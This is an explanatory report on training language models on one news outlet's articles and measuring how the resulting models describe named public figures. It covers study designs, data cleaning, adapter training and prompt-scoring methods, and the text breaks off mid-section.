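# How training a language model on one news outlet changes the way it describes public figures

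## What is being measured, and why anyone measures it

A language model is a computer program that uses patterns in a large body of text to estimate which word is likely to come next in a sentence. Anyone who has a copy can train it further on a smaller body of text, such as several years of one newspaper's articles. The model then tends to describe politicians in words closer to those the newspaper uses. Researchers have measured this shift since the early 2020s, some to study newspapers and some because they worry about the models.

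Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) give a small example in *COMMUNITYLM*. They trained one version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, on about 4.7 million tweets by Republican-leaning users in the United States, and another on the same number of tweets by Democratic-leaning users. They then gave both versions the unfinished sentence "Dr. Fauci is a". Anthony Fauci led the US government's infectious-disease institute and became the public face of the response to COVID-19. In the Republican version, the most likely next word was "liar" (2.96%), followed by "joke" (2.67%) and "hero" (2.13%). In the Democratic version, the most likely word was "hero" (10.36%), and neither "liar" nor "joke" was in the top five.

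The tweets came from two communities of Twitter users, not from a news outlet, so the figures are not evidence about any newspaper. They do show what this kind of measurement looks like and how easy it is to overstate. It would be an overstatement to say that the Republican model calls Fauci a liar, because "liar" has a probability of about 3% and "hero" is close behind. The five most likely words together have only 11% of the probability in the Republican model and 20% in the Democratic one. The solid finding is a difference of degree, with "hero" nearly five times as probable after training on one set of tweets as on the other.

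### How training moves a word

GPT-2 predicts the next word in a text from the words before it. It computes a score for every entry in a fixed vocabulary (strictly, the entries are pieces of words) and converts the scores into probabilities. To generate text, the software picks a word according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The text that a user supplies at the start is called the *prompt*.

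The scores depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. The GPT-2 in the Fauci example has 124 million of them. Training sets their values. The training software feeds in a real sentence, looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the word that came next, and computes a penalty of −ln *p*. It then changes the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. Developers first do this on a very large general collection of text to produce a *base model*. *Fine-tuning* is further training of the base model on a smaller collection. When that collection consists of raw articles, some papers call this "continued pretraining" or "domain adaptation" instead. An *outlet model* is a base model fine-tuned only on one news outlet's articles.

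An invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that after the words "Jane Doe is a" a base model gives "reformer" 1% and "fraud" 1%. Outlet A has printed those four words 200 times, with "reformer" next on 40 occasions and "fraud" on none. Outlet B has also printed them 200 times, with "fraud" next on 30 occasions and "reformer" on two. When "reformer" turns up in Outlet A's articles the penalty is −ln 0.01, about 4.6, and the adjustment raises the score of "reformer" in that position. Since the probabilities must add up to 100%, other words lose a little. The average penalty is lowest where the model's probabilities match the proportions in the articles, which for "reformer" in Outlet A is 40 in 200, or 20%. Suppose training stops somewhat short of that:

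| Word after "Jane Doe is a" | Base model | Outlet A's articles | Outlet A model | Outlet B's articles | Outlet B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reformer | 1% | 20% | 12% | 1% | 1% |
| fraud | 1% | 0% | 0.4% | 15% | 9% |

In a case this simple, counting phrases would be enough and would take almost no computation. But a model can learn more than the exact phrase, because it uses the same parameters for different sentences. Training on "Doe's long record of reform" can also make the model more likely to describe Doe as a "reformer".

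Some evidence suggests that this happens with real text. Palakodety, KhudaBukhsh and Carbonell (2020), in *Mining Insights from Large-Scale Corpora Using Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained a model on comments that viewers had left under Indian news channels' YouTube videos before the 2019 general election. To fill the blank in "Vote for ___", the model gave "Modi", the prime minister's name, a probability of 0.23, and "Rahul", for the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, 0.0065. The researchers then deleted every comment containing the phrase "vote for Modi" and trained again. The probability of "Modi" dropped to 0.10, still far above the 0.004 for "Rahul". They read this as a sign that the model had picked up support for Modi from the remaining comments. That may be right, but a name could also get a higher probability just because commenters type it often.

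Their model was BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which differs from GPT-2 in a way that matters for measurement. BERT fills blanks. It takes in the words on both sides of a gap and assigns probabilities to the missing word, so researchers give it a *cloze prompt*, a sentence with one word blanked out. GPT-2 only continues, so it needs a *prefix prompt*, the opening of a sentence, such as "Jane Doe is a very". Blank-filling yields a ranked list of single words, which is convenient for comparing outlets. Continuation can yield a whole phrase, which carries more but needs interpreting. (Some papers in this field describe GPT-2 as a "masked" model, the usual term for the blank-filling sort. It isn't one.)

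### The outlet, the model and the person

A sentence that an outlet model generates about Jane Doe is the output of a program trained on the newspaper's text. Readers can easily mistake it for the newspaper's opinion of her, or even for information about her.

Srivatsa and Srinivasa (2023), in *Characterizing Latent Perspectives of Media Houses Towards Public Figures*, trained a separate GPT-2 model for each of four news outlets. Their printed examples omit the names of outlets and people. One outlet's model generated "an immature, perhaps naive, leader" for a politician, while another's generated "a true patriot" for the same politician. This report uses *descriptions* to mean short generated statements like these that attribute a quality to a named person or organisation. Srivatsa and Srinivasa call them characterisations. They present the contrast as a difference between the outlets' views,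 which may well be correct.

Another example from the study shows how attribution can be lost when a model is trained on news articles. The outlet model described a politician in terms like "threatening, stoking violence". The most similar sentence in the outlet's own articles reported that a prominent leader had likened this politician to a terrorist. The outlet was reporting someone else's insult, but the generated sentence applies something like it to the politician without naming a speaker. The study counts the pair as a success because both sentences concern the same person and are close enough in meaning. The pair is closer to a failure as a measure of the newspaper's own views, and the problem could recur because news articles often quote people's opponents.

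Whether a description is true of the person is a separate question. Srivatsa, Malakar and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-shot Entity and Tweet Characterization with Designed Conditional Prompts and Contexts*, generated 5,600 outputs from the models of seven outlets and had one human evaluator per outlet read them. The evaluators judged 36% to be both relevant to the person and factually correct. Because this criterion combines relevance and accuracy, we can't tell how many of the other outputs were relevant but false. The researchers sensibly didn't ask these evaluators whether the qualities were deserved, since an evaluator's own opinion of a politician would influence the answer. Accuracy is also the wrong test of how well a model reflects an outlet, because a good model of a newspaper that prints falsehoods should generate some falsehoods.

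Measuring a change also requires a starting point. The obvious choice is the base model, but it is not neutral. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examined the training collections of several open models and found left-leaning documents between 1.66 and 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones. Older base models can also be too incoherent to use, as Srivatsa and colleagues found when they gave the same prompts to GPT-2 without fine-tuning. Comparing outlet models with one another avoids that problem, but it can show only that two outlets' models differ, not which of them moved or how far. *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models* (2023), which applies a similar method to online communities, also measures the base model and describes this as an advance on earlier work.

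### An instrument or a hazard

Much of the research uses fine-tuned models to study the people who wrote the training text. Srivatsa and colleagues hope that such models can serve as "proxy experts" on a body of news, so that a researcher who cannot read tens of thousands of articles can prompt the model instead. Palakodety and colleagues were motivated by how slow and expensive opinion surveys are. Jiang and colleagues wanted to give people a way to explore how the other political side sees the world, though they add that their model is no substitute for engaging with the community itself. All three groups want the model to take on the slant of its training text.

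Other researchers are concerned about users, who normally don't know which newspapers went into the training data when they ask a model about a politician. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued the training of Meta's open model Llama 2 13b on Chinese news articles that the government had scripted. After only 6,400 articles, the model's answers to Chinese prompts about China's leaders, institutions and political system were more favourable to the government than the base model's almost 80% of the time. The researchers worry that models turn strategic rhetoric into text that looks objective.

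A model that has absorbed the slant of its source is thus a success for people building an instrument and a warning for people studying the hazard. An instrument should reproduce what is in the articles and add nothing, so it is faulty if the slant spreads to subjects the articles don't cover. For a study of the hazard, that spread may be the main finding.

Roughly this kind of spread does occur. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 147 dry, factually defensible policy texts from right-leaning American think tanks, mostly about tax and economics. On prompts meant to elicit extreme views, the share of answers rated highly extreme rose from 0.4% to 24.7%. With 92 texts from left-leaning think tanks, it rose to 5.1%. The two collections differ in size and subject, so the gap between 24.7% and 5.1% is weak evidence of a difference between left and right.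 The rise from 0.4% is harder to dismiss. Explainers about tax policy contain few extreme views for a model to copy, so the rise should concern anyone who uses a tuned model to infer a newspaper's views.

### From word vectors to generated descriptions

Before researchers trained language models on individual outlets, they compared outlets using word vectors, which are lists of numbers computed so that words appearing in similar surroundings get similar lists. Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Biased Terms in News Articles*, built one set of vectors from left-wing outlets and another from right-wing outlets, aligned the two sets and looked for the words whose positions differed most. Of the words with the largest distances, 31% had the potential to induce bias. HuffPost and Breitbart are one pair that researchers have compared in this way, according to *The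 Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023), a review of the field. The method can flag words that two camps use differently, but it doesn't produce statements about anybody, and a human reader still has to explain why a distance is large.

Fine-tuned BERT models came closer to producing readable text. In *Measuring Media Bias via Masked Language Modeling*, Guo, Ma and Vosoughi (2022) trained one BERT model for each of ten US news outlets and had each model fill the blanks in sentences about five polarised topics. They used the ten most likely words for each prompt to measure the distance between every pair of outlets. They compared outlets by topic and did not focus on named people.

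The two GPT-2 studies already mentioned, by Srivatsa, Srinivasa and their co-workers, combine these elements. They use one model per outlet, put a named person in the prompt, and take the generated description as the result. They are the closest published match to the subject here, but their models are outdated. The larger GPT-2 that both used for news has 345 million parameters, against 13 billion in the Llama model that Waight and colleagues trained. Without fine-tuning, it could barely produce a coherent sentence when prompted about a politician. A method that worked on such a model may work better on a current one, or it may be hindered by behaviour that developers have since trained in, such as declining to judge politicians.

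Nobody appears to have published a study that trains a separate copy of a current model on each news outlet and tests how it describes named people. The closest recent studies each differ from this design in an important way. Waight and colleagues repeated their experiment on the newer Llama 3.1, and their prompts cover political leaders, but the scripted articles ran in many party and commercial newspapers at once, so the slant is the government's rather than any one newspaper's. They also added a control that the GPT-2 studies lack by training models on unscripted state-controlled news about the same topics and dates, and on a random sample of Chinese web text. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, the scripted news most of all, so the script explains only part of the shift.

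In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned separate models on Wikipedia and on Grokipedia, the rival encyclopedia launched by Elon Musk's company xAI, using the 52,304 articles that the two have in common. Matching the articles avoids a problem with newspaper comparisons, where outlets differ in what they cover as well as in how they cover it. They measured how readily the models accepted arguments from left-leaning and right-leaning users. Models normally favoured the left-leaning users, and fine-tuning could largely erase or even reverse that preference. They did not test how training on either encyclopedia changed the way models described particular politicians.

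## Collecting an outlet's articles and training a model on them

Srivatsa and colleagues took a list of web addresses from GDELT, a database that has logged news from around the world since 2015 and that researchers can query through Google's BigQuery. They downloaded the page at each address and extracted its text. They discarded articles with passages in local languages, because GPT-2's training text was English. This left between 18,012 and 95,676 articles for each of seven outlets. They trained a separate copy of the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on each outlet's articles, using the default settings of a standard software library.

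The seven collections ranged from 25 to 283 MB, and the number of articles explains only part of the difference. The largest collection averages about 6.7 kB per article, or some 1,100 words, while the smallest averages just under 1 kB, or about 160 words. The outlet in the smallest collection may publish very short items, or the download may have caught only the opening paragraphs, as often happens on sites with a paywall. Checking the spread of article lengths before training would probably show which. Stray hashtags and emoji also got into the training text, and the researchers had to keep generating text until they had clean English sentences.

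Collecting articles from an archive of saved pages lets other researchers rebuild the same collection later, when the live pages may have changed or disappeared. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) uses 200,000 English articles by 6,877 outlets from CC-News, a public archive that keeps each article's outlet, date and address. An archive may hold only some of an outlet's articles, so it's worth counting them month by month.

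### The 2023 recipe: names, articles, then rewritten clauses

Srivatsa and Srinivasa also started from GDELT, using articles from four outlets between 2015 and 2021. Each outlet had 27,044 to 53,024 articles, or 171 to 364 MB. The researchers processed the text much more heavily before training.

News articles usually give a person's full name, such as "Jane Doe", once and then switch to "Doe" or "she". A model trained on such text therefore has few examples of what follows the full name, which is what the researcher will later put in the prompt. To address this, Srivatsa and Srinivasa used software to replace each pronoun with the name of the person it refers to. They also expanded first names and surnames to the longer name used earlier in the same article.

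The replacement is sensible, but its mistakes are hard to spot afterwards. If an article concerns Jane Doe and her brother John, the expansion rule could match "Doe" to either of them, and a wrong choice attributes one sibling's conduct to the other. If such mistakes are more common in one outlet's articles, they can look like slant. Reading about a hundred replaced sentences from each outlet and counting the errors is a good way to check for this.

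The first fine-tuning used these processed articles and stopped after the loss had levelled off at about 0.6. The loss is the average of the −ln *p* penalties, so 0.6 means the model typically gave the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of e^−0.6, or 55%. A GPT-2 of this size typically gives the correct token a much lower probability on news it wasn't trained on, so the training had presumably gone over the same articles many times, and the model had partly memorised them.

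For the second fine-tuning, the researchers split sentences into clauses and kept people who appeared in more than 500 sentences. They rewrote each clause to the pattern "[Name] is described as [verb]-ing ...", which gave each outlet between 25,075 and 104,027 sentences covering about 69 to 140 people. They set aside the sentences about ten people and trained on the rest until the loss fell below 0.1, which means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 90%. They then prompted the model about those ten people. The second round included no rewritten sentences about them, so the model's output had to draw on the articles from the first round or on patterns learned from sentences about other people.

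An invented sentence shows what the rewriting does:

- Original: "She walked out of the budget talks on Monday."
- With the name put in: "Jane Doe walked out of the budget talks on Monday."
- Rewritten: "Jane Doe is described as walking out of the budget talks on Monday."

The new wording puts something she did on one day where a reader expects a trait. After training on tens of thousands of such sentences, the model will use "is described as" to introduce any piece of news. Several outputs that the researchers counted as successes follow this pattern. One politician is described as "being in State, for a two-day visit to State" (the researchers masked the place name), and another as "being no entry, in the roadshow".

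Including actions has some merit, because a newspaper portrays people partly through what it reports them doing, but the results should then count them as actions. The 2022 recipe produced descriptions without a second round, so a new study could leave that round out. Alternatively, it could build the training sentences only from clauses that state a quality in the original, such as "Doe is stubborn". Clauses of that grammatical type made up 37 to 41% of the rewritten sentences at each outlet, but the type can also include reported speech ("Doe said that ..."), so they would need filtering.

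### How little of the text concerns one person

One of the four collections held 282 MB of text. English runs to roughly four characters per token, so that is about 70 million tokens. Now take a person named in 500 sentences, the threshold in the 2023 recipe, and suppose that a sentence averages 150 characters:

- 500 sentences × 150 characters = 75,000 characters, or about 19,000 tokens
- 75,000 ÷ 282,000,000 = 0.027%, or about one token in 3,800

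The rest of the training covers other people, cricket, the weather and the newspaper's house style, so a falling loss gives almost no information about whether the model has learned anything about this person. In a second round of 68,297 rewritten sentences, the same 500 sentences about this person would make up 0.7%, which is 27 times their share of the first round. This larger share is probably the best reason to have a second round.

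Before training, an easy precaution is to count how many sentences each outlet has about each person and drop anyone whom one of the outlets hardly mentions. A later section covers how many articles it takes to change a description.

### Making the outlets comparable

Suppose that two outlet models describe Doe differently. The newspapers may see her differently, or the two collections may differ in some duller way.

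In the 2022 study, the largest collection of articles was eleven times the size of the smallest. With a fixed number of passes through the text, a larger collection produces more updates and can push its model further from the base model. Sampling every outlet down to the same number of tokens and training for the same number of steps solves this problem. Matching the number of articles isn't enough when one outlet's articles are seven times as long as another's. Stopping at a target loss doesn't work either, because the number of passes needed depends on how much text there is and how repetitive it is. If one outlet has very little text, it is better to drop it than to shrink all the others to match.

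If a politician led the opposition in 2016 and ran a ministry in 2020, any newspaper will describe them differently in those two years. Researchers can match outlets by date by drawing the same number of tokens from each month. To match events as well, they can pair articles from different outlets that name the same people and appeared within a day or two of each other, then train only on the pairs. Pairing takes more work with newspapers than with the two encyclopedias that Elbouanani and colleagues used.

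A drawback of matching by event is that it removes the slant that comes from the choice of stories, as when a paper covers every allegation against Doe and none against her rival. Only the difference in wording remains. If there is enough computing time, it is best to train on both the matched and the unmatched collections, since the gap between the results gives a rough idea of how much of the slant comes from the choice of stories.

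**News and opinion.** Columnists judge politicians more freely than reporters do, so an outlet whose collection is one-fifth columns will look harsher, or more adoring, than one with hardly any. Page labels often identify columns, as do web addresses, which on many sites include the word "opinion". To avoid this distortion, researchers can leave opinion out for every outlet or train a separate model on it. Neither of the GPT-2 studies mentions doing either.

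Researchers also choose whether to train on headlines or full articles. *Qbias* (2023) fine-tuned models on slanted news and got its best results from headlines. This may be because articles quote many people the writer disagrees with, but that is an untested guess. Headlines are also too short to include much about most people.

**Agency copy.** News agencies such as the Associated Press (AP) and Reuters supply the same story to many outlets, so two collections can contain identical sentences about the same politician. Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% of the articles in their sample were near-copies of an article at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, since they sampled only about 28% of the archive and many copies' partners were missing. They labelled 150 of the matched pairs by origin:

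| Why the two articles match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same agency story | 52 |
| Outlets with the same owner | 40 |
| Other syndicated material | 22 |
| Same press release | 8 |
| Republished by an aggregator | 1 |
| False match (login pages, paywall notices and the like) | 27 |

If both outlets print the same news agency articles, the models trained on them will be more alike than if they had been trained only on each outlet's own reporting. If only one outlet prints an agency article, the agency's wording counts as that outlet's.

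The detector cuts the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping runs of five words. It estimates what fraction of the distinct runs in two articles appear in both, and flags the pair if that fraction is 0.6 or higher. A shortcut called MinHash makes this feasible without comparing every pair of articles in full. The false matches all came from standard page text. When Metales and colleagues deleted every line that occurred in at least 20 articles before running the detector, the proportion of correct matches in the labelled sample rose from 82% to 97%. Training an outlet model requires this cleaning anyway, because the model will otherwise learn to generate subscription notices.

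Agency stories are rarely published unchanged. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) describes how agency staff, regional bureaus and local papers could each edit or shorten a story. The detector works well on stories edited this way. When Metales and colleagues removed the agency credit and first line from 200 articles and cut the last 30%, the detector still linked 92% of them to their originals. But when they had language models reword the same 200 articles, it linked none. Rewording is also common in practice. *Rewrite the News* (2026) traced one agency's use of foreign agencies' reports and found that the reuse was rarely literal and fell mostly in the middle of articles.

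The blind spot is tolerable here because the aim is to measure the outlet's choice of words. A reworded story may keep the agency's angle, but the outlet chose the new wording.

Filtering by credit line is cruder. *Sampling the News Producers* (2018) found lines such as "The Associated Press contributed to this report" at CBS News, Fox News, Breitbart and The Huffington Post, among others. Such a line can also appear under an article that is mostly the outlet's own work, so it is better to check these articles than to delete them automatically. The headline is worth keeping even when the body is deleted, because outlets sometimes rewrite it. In an example from the same study, AP's headline said that scholars found a White House gaffe unhelpful to US-China ties, while Fox News ran the story as "Chinese scholars rip White House staff after name mix up".

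Researchers should keep agency copy if they are studying what an outlet's readers see, and remove it if they are studying how the outlet's journalists write.

### Choosing a current model to start from

GPT-2 came only as a base model. Many current open models also come in a chat version, which the developer has trained further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. The base model is usually the better starting point, because the chat version's extra training tends to include even-handedness about politics. The chat version does have the advantage of being coherent and easy to prompt.

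Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B the same 84 sentence openings. After "Donald Trump's presidency was", the base model continued "a disaster for the environment". After "Medicare for All would", it continued "be a disaster for the American people". The chat model responded to the first with dates and a list of key aspects, and to the second with a neutral account of the policy. Yet its internal activity still encoded partisan distinctions, since a simple classifier could use that activity to tell Republican lawmakers' tweets from Democratic ones.

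So a chat model might learn a newspaper's view of Doe and still generate a balanced list about her, and the researcher would record no shift. This doesn't always happen, since the think-tank texts described earlier shifted GPT-4.1, a chat model, a lot. But a null result from a chat model is hard to interpret, and a base model avoids this problem.

Base models also differ in how readily they change. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six open base models on web text from after each model's original training data ended, then tested them on questions drawn from daily news. On events from after that point, the score of OLMo 2 7B rose by 0.09 and that of Gemma 3 1B by 0.07, while Llama 3.2 1B got slightly worse. The researchers suspect that models with more original training for their size change less. Six models are weak evidence for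 that, and one of them doesn't fit the pattern. Still, if an outlet model hardly differs from its base model, the cause may be that the base model is hard to change rather than that the newspaper is neutral.

OLMo 2's developers also publish its training data, so a researcher can check whether the outlet's articles were already in it. With most other models, the practical substitute is to use articles published after the training cutoff.

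Some projects need an outlet model that can hold a conversation. For these, Öncel and colleagues recommend training the base model on the new text first and applying chat training afterwards. In both models they tried, the news knowledge survived the chat training. It is less clear whether a slant would survive, because chat training pushes towards neutral answers.

### Raw articles or questions and answers

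Much recent work on training models with news aims to make them answer factual questions, and raw articles work poorly for that purpose. Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, trained chat models on 75 invented news items. After this training, the models did far worse on follow-up questions than when they had the item in the prompt. Training on questions and answers that the model had generated from the news closed much of the gap, but almost all of the benefit disappeared when the news item preceded its questions in the same training example.

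In *PASTA*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) used 128 real Japanese entertainment articles to train the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Training only on questions and answers raised accuracy from 0.02 to 0.26. Adding 200 paraphrases of each article and a stage that trained the model to prefer correct answers over its own attempts raised it to 0.68. With ten times as many questions, it reached 0.82.

Converting a newspaper into questions and answers before training would be a mistake for an outlet model, even if these numbers seem to favor it. A language model writes the questions, answers and paraphrases, so the adjectives are its own. The converted text keeps the newspaper's facts but not its wording.

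Leaving out the articles can also reduce factual recall. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained the same chat model separately on each of 150 Wikipedia articles, keeping the questions about each article the same but varying the text alongside them. They then used cloze prompts to test facts that the training questions had not covered. Recall rose by 0.094 over the untrained model when training included the full article, but fell by 0.132 with the questions alone. A version of the article rewritten in neutral prose did as well as the original, at +0.097, so a test of facts can't detect the loss of an article's style. A model trained on tidied versions of an outlet's articles could therefore pass every factual check without learning the style the study is meant to measure.

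### Adapters or full training

Full training changes every parameter in the model. The main alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small add-on called an *adapter*. Most of a model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Where the base model uses a matrix *W*, the adapted model uses

*W* + γ*BA*

where *B* and *A* are two much thinner matrices and γ is a fixed scaling factor. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries. At *rank* 128, *B* is 4,096 by 128 and *A* is 128 by 4,096, which makes about 1 million trainable numbers, or 6% of the original.

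One outlet's articles are unlikely to exceed an adapter's capacity, despite its small size. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, adapters learn as well as full training does until the data exceed their capacity, and then learn less efficiently. Öncel and colleagues used about 6 billion tokens, some 85 times the 282 MB collection. Full training raised Llama 3.2 3B's score on questions about events after its cutoff from 0.484 to 0.540, while adapters reached 0.525 at rank 128 and 0.534 at rank 256. These gaps may be noise, since the score moved by 0.015 when the researchers repeated the full training of this model.

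But those scores measure facts, and a description depends on small differences in word probabilities. The survey *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that adapters shift those probabilities less than full training does, and mostly in places such as the openings of sentences. The evidence comes from training models to follow instructions, so it may not carry over to news. If it does, an adapter will understate an outlet's slant. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues also found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2025) that the two methods leave the model's matrices with very different structures. A study should therefore not compare an adapter for one outlet with a fully trained model for another.

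Adapters are thought to disrupt a model's existing abilities less than full training does. In *MiCA Learns More Knowledge Than LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* (2026), LoRA, an adapter method, and full training scored almost the same on newly learned material (29.4% and 30.4%), but full training caused more forgetting. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training, may explain much of this difference. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that full training of GPT-2 causes less forgetting at a lower learning rate, and that there was always a fully trained version that learned more and forgot less than LoRA.

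The learning rate needs to be chosen carefully with either method. Öncel and colleagues got the best balance for full training with rates between 0.00001 and 0.00005. Thinking Machines found that adapters do best at about ten times the best rate for full training. It also found that adapters should cover all the model's layers, whereas the original LoRA paper advised adapting only the attention layers. It is reasonable to tune the rate on held-out articles from one outlet and then use that rate for every outlet.

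Adapters are the practical choice for most studies of this kind. Öncel and colleagues found that they saved memory but were no faster. Comparing ten outlets with a few repeat runs requires dozens of trained models, which adapters allow researchers to store as one base model plus dozens of fairly small files. Researchers can also switch the adapter off to recover the exact base model for comparison.

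It helps to record every setting and check that it is the same for each outlet. Pulici and colleagues list four of their own mistakes that each produced a clean but wrong result. One was a default training length that reversed a comparison between two kinds of training text. Another was running the tests at a different numerical precision from the training.

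## Prompting for descriptions and extracting the adjectives

To find out how a model trained on one outlet describes Jane Doe, a researcher has to start a sentence about her, let the model finish it, and then work out which of the new words describe her and whether they are favourable. The wording of the prompt and the choice of scoring software can both change the result a great deal.

### Continuing a sentence or filling a blank

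A model may continue the prefix prompt "Jane Doe is a very" with a description of her, such as "stubborn negotiator", or with something else, such as "long way behind in the polls". In a cloze prompt such as "Jane Doe is a very ___ politician", almost any word that fits is an adjective about Doe. But the blank normally holds one entry from the model's vocabulary, so the model may be able to fill it with "stubborn" but probably not with "power-hungry".

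Small words in the prompt restrict the answers too. "Jane Doe is a" makes "honest" and "incompetent" unlikely, because both would need "an". Adding "very" solves that problem but favours qualities that come in degrees, such as "corrupt", over those that don't, such as "convicted".

*Capturing Topic Framing via Masked Language Modeling* (Guo, Ma and Vosoughi, 2023) compared several kinds of cloze prompt on models of ten US outlets. It used each kind to rank the outlets by similarity and checked the rankings against human judgements using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. Statements with a missing adjective or noun, such as "Obamacare is ___", reached 0.46, and questions with a missing word reached 0.44. Complete questions followed by a blank for "yes", "maybe" or "no" reached about 0.35. Without ties, a τ of 0.46 means that the two rankings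 put 73% of pairs in the same order, compared with about 67% for 0.35. The standard deviations are 0.07 or more, so the gap between statements and questions with a missing word means little, but leaving out the adjective does seem to work better than asking for a "yes", "maybe" or "no".

Those prompts were about topics, not people. Guo and colleagues allowed only a pair of opposites, such as "good" and "bad", in the blank because the models sometimes filled it with unrelated words. They also tried automatically blanking out words in real articles. This did nearly as well (0.44), although some of the blanks were useless. In one, every outlet's model gave "the" a probability above 0.99.

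### The typicality score

Some adjectives are likely after anybody's name. If a model gives "popular" a high probability for Jane Doe, it may do the same for every other politician. Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021), in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, corrected for this when they studied the stereotypes of social groups in language models. Applied to a person, their typicality score is

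log( P(word given name) / P(word given no name) )

A score above 0 means that the name makes the word more likely, and a score below 0 means that it makes the word less likely. Here is an invented example for "Jane Doe is a very ___ politician", using natural logarithms:

| Model and word | Probability with "Jane Doe" | Probability with no name | Ratio | Typicality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet A, "popular" | 6% | 8% | 0.75 | −0.29 |
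| Outlet A, "stubborn" | 3% | 0.5% | 6 | 1.79 |
| Outlet B, "stubborn" | 3% | 2.5% | 1.2 | 0.18 |

In Outlet A's model, "popular" is twice as likely as "stubborn" after Doe's name, but "stubborn" better distinguishes her from other people. Both outlets' models give "stubborn" a 3% probability after her name, so comparing raw probabilities would show no difference between them. The typicality scores show that Outlet B's model is about as likely to use "stubborn" for nearly anyone else, while Outlet A's model uses it mainly for Doe.

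The score can be high for rare words that the model would almost never generate. If a name raises a word's probability from 0.0001% to 0.002%, the score is 3.0, well above that of "stubborn". Choenni and colleagues avoided most such cases by re-ranking only the 200 most probable words by typicality. In their example "why are old people so bad with", the re-ranking kept "memory" first but replaced "math", "money" and "children" near the top of the list with "alcohol", "technology" and "dates".

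Earlier work with masked language models estimated the "no name" probability by blanking out the name of the group as well as the adjective. GPT-style models have no blank token, so they need a substitute, such as "The politician is a very" or an average over a few hundred other politicians' names. The average is probably safer, because a phrase like "the politician" has connotations of its own. The substitute has to be the same for every outlet.

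Guo and colleagues made a related correction by dividing each word's probability by another model's probability for the same word. Agreement with the human rankings rose from 0.22 with no correction to 0.42 when they divided by the base model's probability, and to 0.44 when they instead used a model trained on all ten outlets together. The two corrections work well together. Suppose the base model gives "stubborn" 1% with Doe's name and 0.5% without, for a typicality score of 0.69. Training on Outlet A's articles then added 1.79 − 0.69 = 1.10 to the score, and the other 0.69 was already present in the base model.

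### Eight ways to start the sentence

Srivatsa and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much the prompt matters. They generated ten outputs for each combination of eight prefix prompts, seven outlet models and ten people, for a total of 700 outputs per prompt and 5,600 in all. One program marked the adjectives and another labelled each output as positive or negative. Human evaluators judged whether each output was relevant to the person and whether it described them.

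| Prompt: name, then ... | Outputs with an adjective (of 700) | Favourable | Relevant and descriptive | Failed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is regarded as a | 531 | 97.6% | 31.0% | 60 |
| is known as | 372 | 97.0% | 25.0% | 189 |
| is called the | 349 | 97.0% | 15.7% | 349 |
| can be inferred as a | 519 | 95.7% | 20.4% | 126 |
| is a very | 548 | 95.1% | 45.3% | 89 |
| can be described as a | 538 | 94.7% | 29.4% | 93 |
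| probably is a | 424 | 84.3% | 19.9% | 141 |
| lacks | 424 | 46.4% | 25.7% | 287 |

The models and the people are the same in every row, so the 51-point spread in favourable outputs comes from the prompts. The spread between outlets and people is smaller: when all eight prompts are pooled, the favourable share for a single outlet and person ranges from 76% to 96%. One prompt, "lacks", accounts for most of the spread between prompts. Without it, that spread shrinks to 13 points and the favourable share of the whole experiment rises from 88.5% to 94.5%. An overall figure such as "88% of descriptions were favourable" therefore depends as much on the list of prompts as on the newspapers.

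English usage probably explains the pattern. Writers tend to use "is regarded as a" before words like "pioneer", and "lacks" before something a person ought to have. Prompts of the first kind leave little room for outlets to differ, because the model describes nearly everyone favorably. To detect criticism, a study needs some prompts that make criticism easy, and it should use them for every outlet and report each prompt separately.

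The percentages also depend on the sentiment program, which had no neutral label. Half the outputs for "is called the" contained no adjective, and many of those may have been titles or plain facts that the program labeled positive for lack of a neutral option. The 46.4% for "lacks" also looks suspicious, because the program could count an insult such as "Doe lacks integrity" as praise by responding to the word "integrity".

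The last column of the table counts the outputs that the researchers discarded before they had ten clean English sentences for each combination. For "is called the", they discarded 349 outputs, a third of the total, and kept 700. If one outlet's model fails more often than another's, the sentences kept from it may not be typical of its output, so the results should include the failure rate.

The outputs did worse in the human evaluation than in the automatic counts. Of the 5,600 outputs, evaluators judged 36.0% relevant and only 26.6% both relevant and descriptive. The prompt "is a very" did best, but only 45.3% of its outputs were usable. Each outlet had only one evaluator, so a low score for an outlet could reflect either a strict evaluator or a poor model.

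"Is a very" is a reasonable default but may not be the best prompt for every kind of text. When Srivatsa and colleagues repeated the test on models trained on tweets, "is regarded as a" did best, with 70.8% of outputs describing the person, compared with 60.4% for "is a very". Each prompt had only 48 outputs, so the gap is five outputs and could be chance. Their test without a prompt was more useful. Given only a name, the models produced random outputs that didn't describe the person.

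### Which adjectives belong to the person

With "is a very", 548 outputs contained an adjective but only 317 passed the human check for relevance and description. At least 231 outputs therefore had an adjective and still failed. One likely reason is that the program counted adjectives anywhere in the output. Take this invented continuation:

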